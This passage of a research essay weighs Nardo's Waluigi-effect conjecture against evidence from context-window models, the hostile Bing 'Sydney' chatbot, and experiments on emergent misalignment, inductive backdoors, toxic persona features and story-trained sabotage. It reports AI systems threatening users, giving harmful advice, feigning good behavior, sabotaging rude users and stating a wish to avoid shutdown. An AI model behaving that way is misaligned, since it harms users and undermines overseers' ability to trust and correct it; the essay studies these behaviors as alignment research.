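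If Bob, the chatbot who says he hates croissants, ever praises one, he can't be a sincere croissant hater. But criticizing croissants can't rule out that he secretly loves them, because a secret croissant lover would criticize them too. Each reply therefore carries some risk of a change that can't be undone. Nardo concludes that the change will eventually happen, and that the secret croissant lover is therefore an attractor.

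That doesn't follow, because a risk that recurs at every step adds up to certainty only if it doesn't shrink too fast. In a simple example from one commenter on the essay, Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Each A then halves the odds that the character is Waluigi.

| A's so far, with no B | Chance that the speaker is Waluigi | Chance that the next step is B |
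|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.05% |

The chance that the first *n* steps are all A is

$$P(n \text{ A's}) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The probability of seeing no B approaches one half and never falls below it, so the chance of ever seeing a B is one half, not one. Another commenter explains that this is because a perfect Bayesian predictor that updates its weights after every step produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as one that picks a character at the start and keeps it.

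The evidence is still asymmetric, because an A is one bit of evidence for Luigi while a B is conclusive evidence for Waluigi. This asymmetry would make a switch to Waluigi sudden, but it doesn't make a switch more likely.

Seeing a B is conclusive only because this Luigi never says it. If he said it once in 1,000 steps, a single B would multiply the odds of Waluigi by 500, and nine A's in a row would roughly cancel that increase. A third commenter notes that stories also contain good characters who pretend to be bad. Nardo accepts this but expects these characters to have little weight, and adds that they would still be deceptive and give forbidden answers.

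### The reply from limited memory

The best defense of the attractor claim came from other commenters. A language model can use only the text in its context window, so in a long conversation it loses old evidence. Suppose the window holds ten steps. Even after a thousand A's in a row, the model can use only the last ten, so the chance of Waluigi never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of a B at each step is half that, or 1 in 2,050. Because this chance stops shrinking, a B is certain to come eventually. Once the floor is reached, the expected wait is 2,050 steps.

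The commenter who worked out the floor also assumes that once Waluigi has said B, he says only B, because he has no reason left to pretend. Under that assumption, the window always contains a B from then on, so Luigi can't return and the conversation stays with Waluigi.

Without that assumption, limited memory also allows Luigi to return. If Waluigi keeps saying A half the time, he will eventually say ten A's in a row, and the last B will drop out of the window. The expected wait for such a run is 2<sup>11</sup> − 2 = 2,046 steps, so the conversation would spend about half its time with a B in memory and half without. Nardo's essay describes rude people as "sometimes rude and sometimes polite", which fits this version better than the one in which Waluigi permanently stops pretending.

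Nardo's follow-up essay, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, describes a model with a fixed context window as a finite-state Markov chain, a process with a limited number of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state is all the text in the window. If the model gives every token a nonzero probability, as it does under the plainest sampling method, the chain can get from any text that fills the window to any other, and it keeps returning to all of its states. The model's limited memory therefore guarantees a return from the opposite character as well as a drift to it, and what matters is how long each takes.

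Nardo conceded in the comments that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". A model could instead get stuck in another nearly permanent state, such as repeating one word endlessly. Nardo also doubted that "attractor" was the right term, and meant that a luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while a waluigi's can jump to nearly 100% with a single token.

### What longer context windows do

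In the example, a model that remembers *n* steps takes 2(2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1) steps on average to produce a B. The table compares this with the wait for a Waluigi who produces a B only 1% of the time.

| Steps remembered | Wait if Waluigi slips half the time | Wait if Waluigi slips 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,050 | 211 |
| 100 | About 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 373 |
| 1,000 | More than 10<sup>300</sup> | About 2.3 million |

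If the Waluigi is careless, a memory of 100 steps is enough to make the reply irrelevant. A careful one takes much longer to rule out, because each good act is only slight evidence against him. But context windows are now much longer than in early 2023. According to the discussion thread *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026), two Claude models accept a million tokens. Many whole conversations fit in a window that long, so the model never has to drop any evidence. Its effective memory may be shorter, since a user in the thread says that performance used to get much worse well before a window was full.

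The wait also depends on the assumption that Luigi and Waluigi start out equally likely. Evidence from training is stored in the weights, so it doesn't drop out of the context window. If training had made Waluigi a million times less likely than Luigi at the start, the wait with ten remembered steps would be about two billion steps instead of 2,050.

However, a longer memory also keeps a bad act in view for longer. With 20 remembered steps, the run of A's needed to push the last B out of memory would take about two million steps to occur. A model with a long window should therefore turn bad less often but take longer to recover.

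Nardo also answered the A and B example by arguing that training has probably eliminated the careless waluigis, leaving only those that behave perfectly until they encounter a particular phrase, which differs for each. Good behavior is then no evidence against them, however long the window. But this is no longer drift, because the conversation changes when somebody uses the phrase, regardless of how long it has been going on.

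### The evidence from Sydney

Nardo's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney. Microsoft announced it on February 7, 2023, and Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, recalls that it "instantly started misbehaving". Users posted conversations in which it threatened them, called them liars or insisted it loved them. Nardo observed that it often switched from polite to rude but never back, as the attractor claim predicts. Nardo's main example begins with a user asking when the film *Avatar* is showing.

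Nardo took the examples from a list of cases of Bing behaving badly. Such a list can't show how often the chatbot recovered, because a conversation in which it was briefly rude and then became helpful again is much less likely to be included. A commenter also notes that the user in the *Avatar* conversation didn't try to steer the chatbot back to being helpful.

The same commenter had seen chatbots recover. Bing sometimes returned to a fairly normal assistant persona and had to be coaxed back into its hostile one. ChatGPT gave one harmful answer to Nardo's own jailbreak, then refused further requests. These were informal trials, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that recovery never happens.

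Nardo replied that ChatGPT's training had given it a mechanism for spotting bad questions and resetting itself, but another commenter could find no evidence of one. Nardo also asked why the refusal should be attributed to the luigi, since a deceptive waluigi might refuse too. But if a rude reply reveals a waluigi and a polite one may be a waluigi pretending, no transcript can count against the claim. A testable version would need a more specific prediction, for example that an assistant that has misbehaved and recovered will misbehave sooner than one that has not yet misbehaved.

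A rival explanation is that Sydney had received little safety training. A comment under the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023) proposed that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4 and hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

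The commenter treats the lack of reinforcement learning as confirmed, but this evidence doesn't confirm it. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, mentioned models trained with human feedback when he described an update in March 2023, though those models may have been new. A column in Communications of the ACM suggests that Microsoft may have reused feedback training built for an older model, and that this training failed to carry over to the new one. It also considers whether Microsoft deliberately switched off a filter to learn what could go wrong. The details are unclear, but there is little reason to think Sydney was a thoroughly trained assistant.

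Sydney is poor evidence for the main conjecture about training. If the conjecture were right, the better-trained ChatGPT should have behaved worse than Sydney, but it was much harder to provoke.

Weak training could also explain why the hostility lasted. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so a hostile reply makes further hostility more likely, and a model trained mainly to imitate dialogue has learned little about how to recover. Parakhin gave a similar explanation at the time, saying that in long conversations the model became confused about who had said what and continued the pattern, so an argument would most likely go on. Microsoft's quick fix was to limit conversations to a few turns. This explanation doesn't require a character who was pretending all along. If it is right, the chatbot should calm down when the user changes the subject and tone, whereas a waluigi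 with no reason left to pretend should stay hostile.

Sydney did last through reports published online. Bing could search the web, so asking it about Sydney might fill the prompt with reports of Sydney's worst behavior. Those reports also became available as training data for later models. In a 2024 comment, the same writer says that people had seen Sydney-like personas in Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot, possibly because of the published conversations. If so, these models had learned a famous character from the internet rather than developing the opposite of their own.

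### Attractors that aren't opposites

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied open-ended discussions between models and found stable sets of behaviors that don't depend on the topic. This gives some support to Nardo's claim that conversations have attractors. It doesn't show that those attractors are the opposite of the trained character, because a state can be stable without being the opposite.

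The best-known example is evidence against drift to the opposite character. When two copies of Claude talk to each other for long enough, they tend to end up exchanging gratitude and mystical remarks, a state people call the "spiritual bliss attractor". Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". On this view, a long conversation exaggerates the trained character. The conversations don't end with a waluigi, which for Claude would be cold and closed-minded.

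In the conversations with human or simulated users measured so far, a model's shifts in character depend mostly on the latest message, and models given villainous personas tend to drift back to the Assistant. Neither pattern looks like a model moving to the opposite character and staying there.

### Whether reinforcement learning selects for pretenders

Nardo is right that a perfect pretender survives reinforcement learning from human feedback along with the luigi, but its weight doesn't increase relative to the luigi's. Idealized training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model multiplies each character's weight by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is the reward for its replies and β is the strength of the penalty. The pretender and the luigi give identical replies, so they get the same reward and the ratio of their weights doesn't change.

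A commenter asked how training would strengthen a pretender relative to the luigi, and imagined a character that behaves perfectly during training and later rants about toaster ovens. That character would score as well as the luigi in training, yet nobody worries about it. Training strengthens a character relative to the luigi only if the two behave differently while evaluators are watching and the evaluators prefer that character's replies.

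Nardo answered by imagining a thousand characters. In this scenario, training kills those that behave badly, and the survivors see this and learn to deceive. Other commenters objected that training adjusts one set of weights, so there are no separate characters to watch one another's fate.

Mistaken evaluators are a more realistic cause. If people prefer a flattering falsehood to an unwelcome truth, a flatterer earns a higher reward than an honest assistant. When the difference in reward equals β, the flatterer's odds relative to the honest assistant rise by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Training can therefore favor some kinds of deception, but it does so because evaluators prefer the deceiver's replies to the honest ones, whereas Nardo's argument depends on the replies being the same.

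In the comments, Nardo says that the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic shows training making characters "more deceptive". The summary quoted in the essay makes a weaker claim. It lists traits such as a wish to avoid shutdown, a willingness to coordinate with other AIs and an awareness of being a language model, and describes many of them only as possible prerequisites for deception. A model that openly says it doesn't want to be shut down is also a poor example of successful deception, because a successfully deceptive model would say it doesn't mind.

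Comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* raise further doubts. One points out that the study only tested what models say when speaking as an assistant character, which doesn't show what every character in the model wants. Another notes that the two largest models chose the self-preserving answer about 60% of the time before any reinforcement learning, compared with 50% by chance, so at least part of the tendency came from pretraining.

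The results may not hold for other companies' models either. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy depended on model size and that reinforcement learning had no strong effect on it. A commenter who tried to reproduce this on OpenAI's models found sycophancy in some models with further training but in none of the base models. The test was informal, but it suggests that the effect of training depends on how a company does it.

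Finally, Nardo cites remarks by Janus that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to fall into attractor states, such as giving nearly the same answer every time. A commenter replies that the models Janus had documented weren't trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even if the effect is real, a model could just as well get stuck as a luigi. ChatGPT's habit of going back to a polite refusal after a successful jailbreak looks like an example of this.

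## Experiments on trained characters and their opposites

According to the Waluigi conjecture, training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Transcripts of a misbehaving chatbot can't settle this because they don't show how the model behaved before that training. A fair test would use the same method, such as prompting with hostile examples from a fixed set, to try to bring out the opposite trait in the same model before and after the training. The results would support the conjecture if the opposite trait took fewer examples to appear after training, or appeared more often with the same number.

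The test also needs a control, because almost any further training can disrupt a model's existing behavior. If training for kindness makes cruelty easier to bring out, but the same amount of training on recipes does so just as much, the effect isn't due to the kindness.

Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi effect an "empirical phenomenon" and cite several works on jailbreaks and role-play, including one by Shah and colleagues. But Shah and colleagues tested personas only on assistants that had already been trained. Their experiments show that these assistants can be made to adopt a bad character, but not that training made this easier.

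### The same prompts before and after training

The many-shot experiments come close to a fair test of the literal conjecture, which predicts that hostile answers would need fewer examples after post-training. Anil and colleagues found that they needed more, because the curve's intercept rose during post-training while its exponent stayed about the same.

In the curves that Arora and colleagues fitted, the finished assistant continued a long run of answers more reliably than its base model did, whether the answers showed psychopathy or its absence. The result for psychopathic answers seems to favor the conjecture, but the two results together show that the assistant had become better at continuing any pattern of answers.

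Wolf and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models easier to prompt into bad behavior, because a hostile sentence is stronger evidence of a hostile character in a chat model than in its base model. This effect would support the conjecture if it outweighed the chat model's lower starting probability of a hostile character, but it evidently didn't in the models that Anil and colleagues tested.

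### A good character with a bad version

The closest positive case is in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025). A model trained on the benevolent version of a film character acted as the malevolent version in another context. An inductive backdoor is a trigger for bad behavior that a model learns by generalizing from its training data, without memorizing examples of the trigger.

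This result passes the before-and-after test if the new context alone would not have brought out the villain in the original model. But the films have both a good and a bad version of the character, and the model could have learned both in pretraining. Training then led the model to play that character, and the context determined which version it played. Persona selection predicts this without Nardo's explanation or any general tendency for traits to flip.

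A better test would train a model on a hero who has no evil version in any film. If the conjecture is right, this training would still make an evil counterpart easier to elicit, while persona selection alone gives no reason to expect that. Until someone runs this test, the result is mainly a warning against modeling an assistant on a fictional character who has an evil version.

### Emergent misalignment

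In a better-known experiment from early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that this happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses, about 50% of GPT-4.1's and 4.7% of those from an open Qwen coding model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't have this effect.

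The spread of bad behavior from one area to the whole character looks like the flip that Nardo describes, but persona selection explains it equally well, as a shift toward a malicious speaker. The two accounts differ on the role of earlier safety training. If training a good character makes its opposite easier to reach, a model with safety training should start behaving badly more readily than one without it.

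In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on sets of 6,000 incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, became misaligned to a similar degree when the team repeated the experiment on it.

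They also used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers from the reasoning model o3-mini. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. So safety training made little difference in the earlier experiment and gave some protection in this one. It did not make the opposite character easier to bring out in either. But the helpful-only models had also been trained as assistants, so these comparisons test the effect of safety training, not of the whole Assistant persona.

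Drake and Eberstadt tested that wider effect by fine-tuning both the base and finished assistant versions of Qwen2.5 32B. They used either full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, or low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions.

| Training data and method | Base model | Assistant |
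|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, low-rank | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Insecure code, full | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice, low-rank | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Bad medical advice, full | 21.3% | 22.1% |

Only the top row supports the conjecture, and the support is weak. The increase over models trained on secure code was 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points for the base model and 0.8 to 6.3 for the assistant, so the ranges overlap heavily. Bad medical advice had a much larger effect, which was about the same for both.

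The base model and the ordinary assistant differed more clearly under steering. Drake and Eberstadt computed a direction for misalignment from a model's aligned and misaligned answers. Adding this direction to the base model produced misaligned answers, but adding it to the assistant produced none in 800 tries. However, a direction built with the Persona Vectors procedure raised the assistant's rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%.

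### Training that rebounds

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from retraining experiments. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), researchers trained copies of a model on different amounts of "positive" data, such as safe answers, and then retrained each copy on "negative" data. The copies with the most positive training started out best, but got worse fastest and ended up worst, an effect the researchers call rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that larger models rebound more strongly.

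Taken at face value, this result passes the test, because more training in a trait made its opposite easier to train in. But the proposed explanation, unlike Nardo's, is that pretraining on a huge amount of text leaves the model in a stable state, and that the further the model is pushed from this state, the faster it returns. This pull should work in both directions, so a model trained hard to be rude should also become polite again quickly. The pull is toward the base model's mixture of characters, not specifically toward the opposite of the trained character.

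Rebound also concerns changes to the weights, so it doesn't show that a prompt can bring out the opposite character more easily, and the many-shot results suggest that a prompt can't.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning on bad answers had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one to see which caused misalignment.

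The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and also responded strongly to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. The team named it the toxic persona feature. Steering GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features involved sarcasm. The written reasoning of the misaligned reasoning models sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy" or DAN.

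Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. When the team searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

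These results fit persona selection without the waluigi conjecture. The bad character seems to come from ordinary text about bad characters, and it is openly malicious rather than pretending to be good as a waluigi would. Drake and Eberstadt also detected their misalignment direction in the base model, before any assistant training.

The features also indicate that models can go bad in several partly related ways, rather than turning into a single opposite of the Assistant. If fine-tuning reversed the Assistant's character, bad code and bad medical, financial and sports advice should all push the model in much the same direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the four directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, after correcting for the overlap that any two directions in the model would show. Code and medicine scored 0.27, and the other pairs scored between 0.03 and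 0.12.

### Repair with a few good examples

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they instead fine-tuned the misaligned model on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the rate fell to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

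This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was stuck in an opposite character, or waluigi. A waluigi could have written secure code as part of its pretense, so fewer than 150 examples should have changed little. Their large effect suggests that the model had been playing an openly bad character, because good examples are evidence against such a character.

The argument is limited because Nardo's claim is about conversations, in which the weights stay fixed, whereas this repair changed them. A waluigi might also have gone back to pretending, and a low rate of misbehavior on a test can't rule that out. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. He and colleagues had seen misalignment partly return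 after further training on insecure code. The repair may therefore have suppressed the bad character without removing it.

### Steering away from the bad persona

Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment while training Qwen models on bad medical advice. At each step, they steered the model's activations away from the misalignment direction. Misaligned answers instead rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size. Steering away from random directions left the rate unchanged or lowered it.

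Steering the model away from a bad persona left it with more of that persona. This only resembles the Waluigi effect, because the model was learning from bad advice throughout rather than being trained into a good character. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the weights compensated for the steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the bad advice requires a reading of 5 along the persona direction and the steering subtracts 4. The weights then have to learn a reading of 9, which remains when the steering stops.

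*Persona Vectors* proposes the opposite approach, preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during training instead of suppressing it. Neither result requires the good character to create the bad one. In practice, suppressing a persona internally can backfire when the training data still reinforce its behavior.

### Collapse instead of reversal

Emergent misalignment may also damage a model's ability to play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tested this in two GPT and two Qwen models. It compared each original assistant with a version fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, the model rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

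After training on insecure code, the characters' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. A measure of how consistent each character's answers were fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so much of the inconsistency was a side effect of fine-tuning on code. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become worse at everything.

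The misaligned models did not show the reversed moral views we would expect if the Assistant had turned into its opposite. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters. Most of the misaligned models, answering without a role, rated care and fairness highly, along with nearly everything else. A waluigi (the Assistant's opposite) pretending to be good would also rate care and fairness highly, but it should copy the original assistant's more varied answers.

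These results fit neither the conjecture nor the simplest form of persona selection, in which the model switches to a villain and its other characters stay intact. Costa and Vicente think both a switch and a collapse may occur. Their evidence from inside the model is modest and comes only from Qwen3, because they didn't look inside the larger model, Qwen3.5. After training on insecure code, Qwen3's representations of different characters varied along about 10% fewer effective dimensions at the final layer. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the secure-code version was only half a percentage point.

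### Bad characters in the training text

If the bad personas come from a model's training text, changing that text should change them. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights. The team added synthetic documents, including articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. Some models received these documents throughout base-model training, as about 1% of the text, and others received them only in a final stage that made up about 1% of that training. The table shows how often the resulting base models chose the misaligned action in questions drawn from articles.

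| Behavior of the AI in the added text | When added | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | | 45% |
| Bad | Throughout | 51% |
| Bad | Final stage | 74% |
| Good | Throughout | 9% |
| Good | Final stage | 1% |

The models mostly became more like the AI they had read about. The good documents worked very well, even though they often described the AI considering the bad action before rejecting it. Nardo's argument about rules suggests that mentioning a violation makes it more likely, in which case these documents should have worked poorly. Bad documents added throughout training had no effect on a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks. However, the models made all of these choices by default, without a hostile prompt.

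The differences between the models lasted through identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model given good documents throughout training made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model given no added text.

Contrary to the team's expectations, the model that had read bad documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the model with no added documents. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. This resembles Nardo's argument that specifying a trait is harder than specifying whether a character has that trait or its opposite, but here learning about bad behavior seems to have made good behavior easier to train. The effect depended on timing, since some models that read bad documents late stayed more misaligned after post-training.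 It could also be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on stories can affect an assistant's behavior even when the stories contain no AI. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play a user who asked the fine-tuned model for advice on new subjects, such as medicine or home safety.

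| Model | Harmful advice to rude users | Harmful advice to polite users |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 0% |
| Trained on 6,000 harmless stories | 0.9% | 0% |
| Trained on 5,900 harmless and 100 sabotage stories | 16% | 0% |

The middle row is a small test of the conjecture. Thousands of stories about helpful people barely changed how often the model responded to an insult with harmful advice. This sabotage became common only when some of the stories contained it.

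The helper who turns on a rude user resembles a waluigi, and the experiment shows that a model can transfer such a plot from fiction to its own conversations. Nardo's argument about heroes and villains depends on this being possible. But the assistant learned a specific habit from the stories and stayed helpful to polite users.

In further experiments, the researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. They swapped the two habits in half of the experiments. The assistant, this time Kimi-K2.6, used the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it used the dismissive character's habit more often than the helpful one's. The model had learned both habits and used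 the one that belonged to the character it was playing.

This link between character and habit is close to what persona selection predicts, but the researchers see a problem with that account. A story about two people doesn't directly describe the Assistant, and a habit of mentioning bees is unlikely to belong to any character the model learned in pretraining. They suggest that the model carries a habit from a story into a conversation whenever its internal states in the two are similar. In their early tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans, so a character's helpfulness seems to matter more for this similarity than whether the character is an AI.

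A good character who occasionally does something bad may therefore be riskier to base an assistant on than an obvious villain. The size of that risk in real training is uncertain. A base model picked up the habits much less often when the team mixed the bees-and-crows stories into text resembling ordinary pretraining data.
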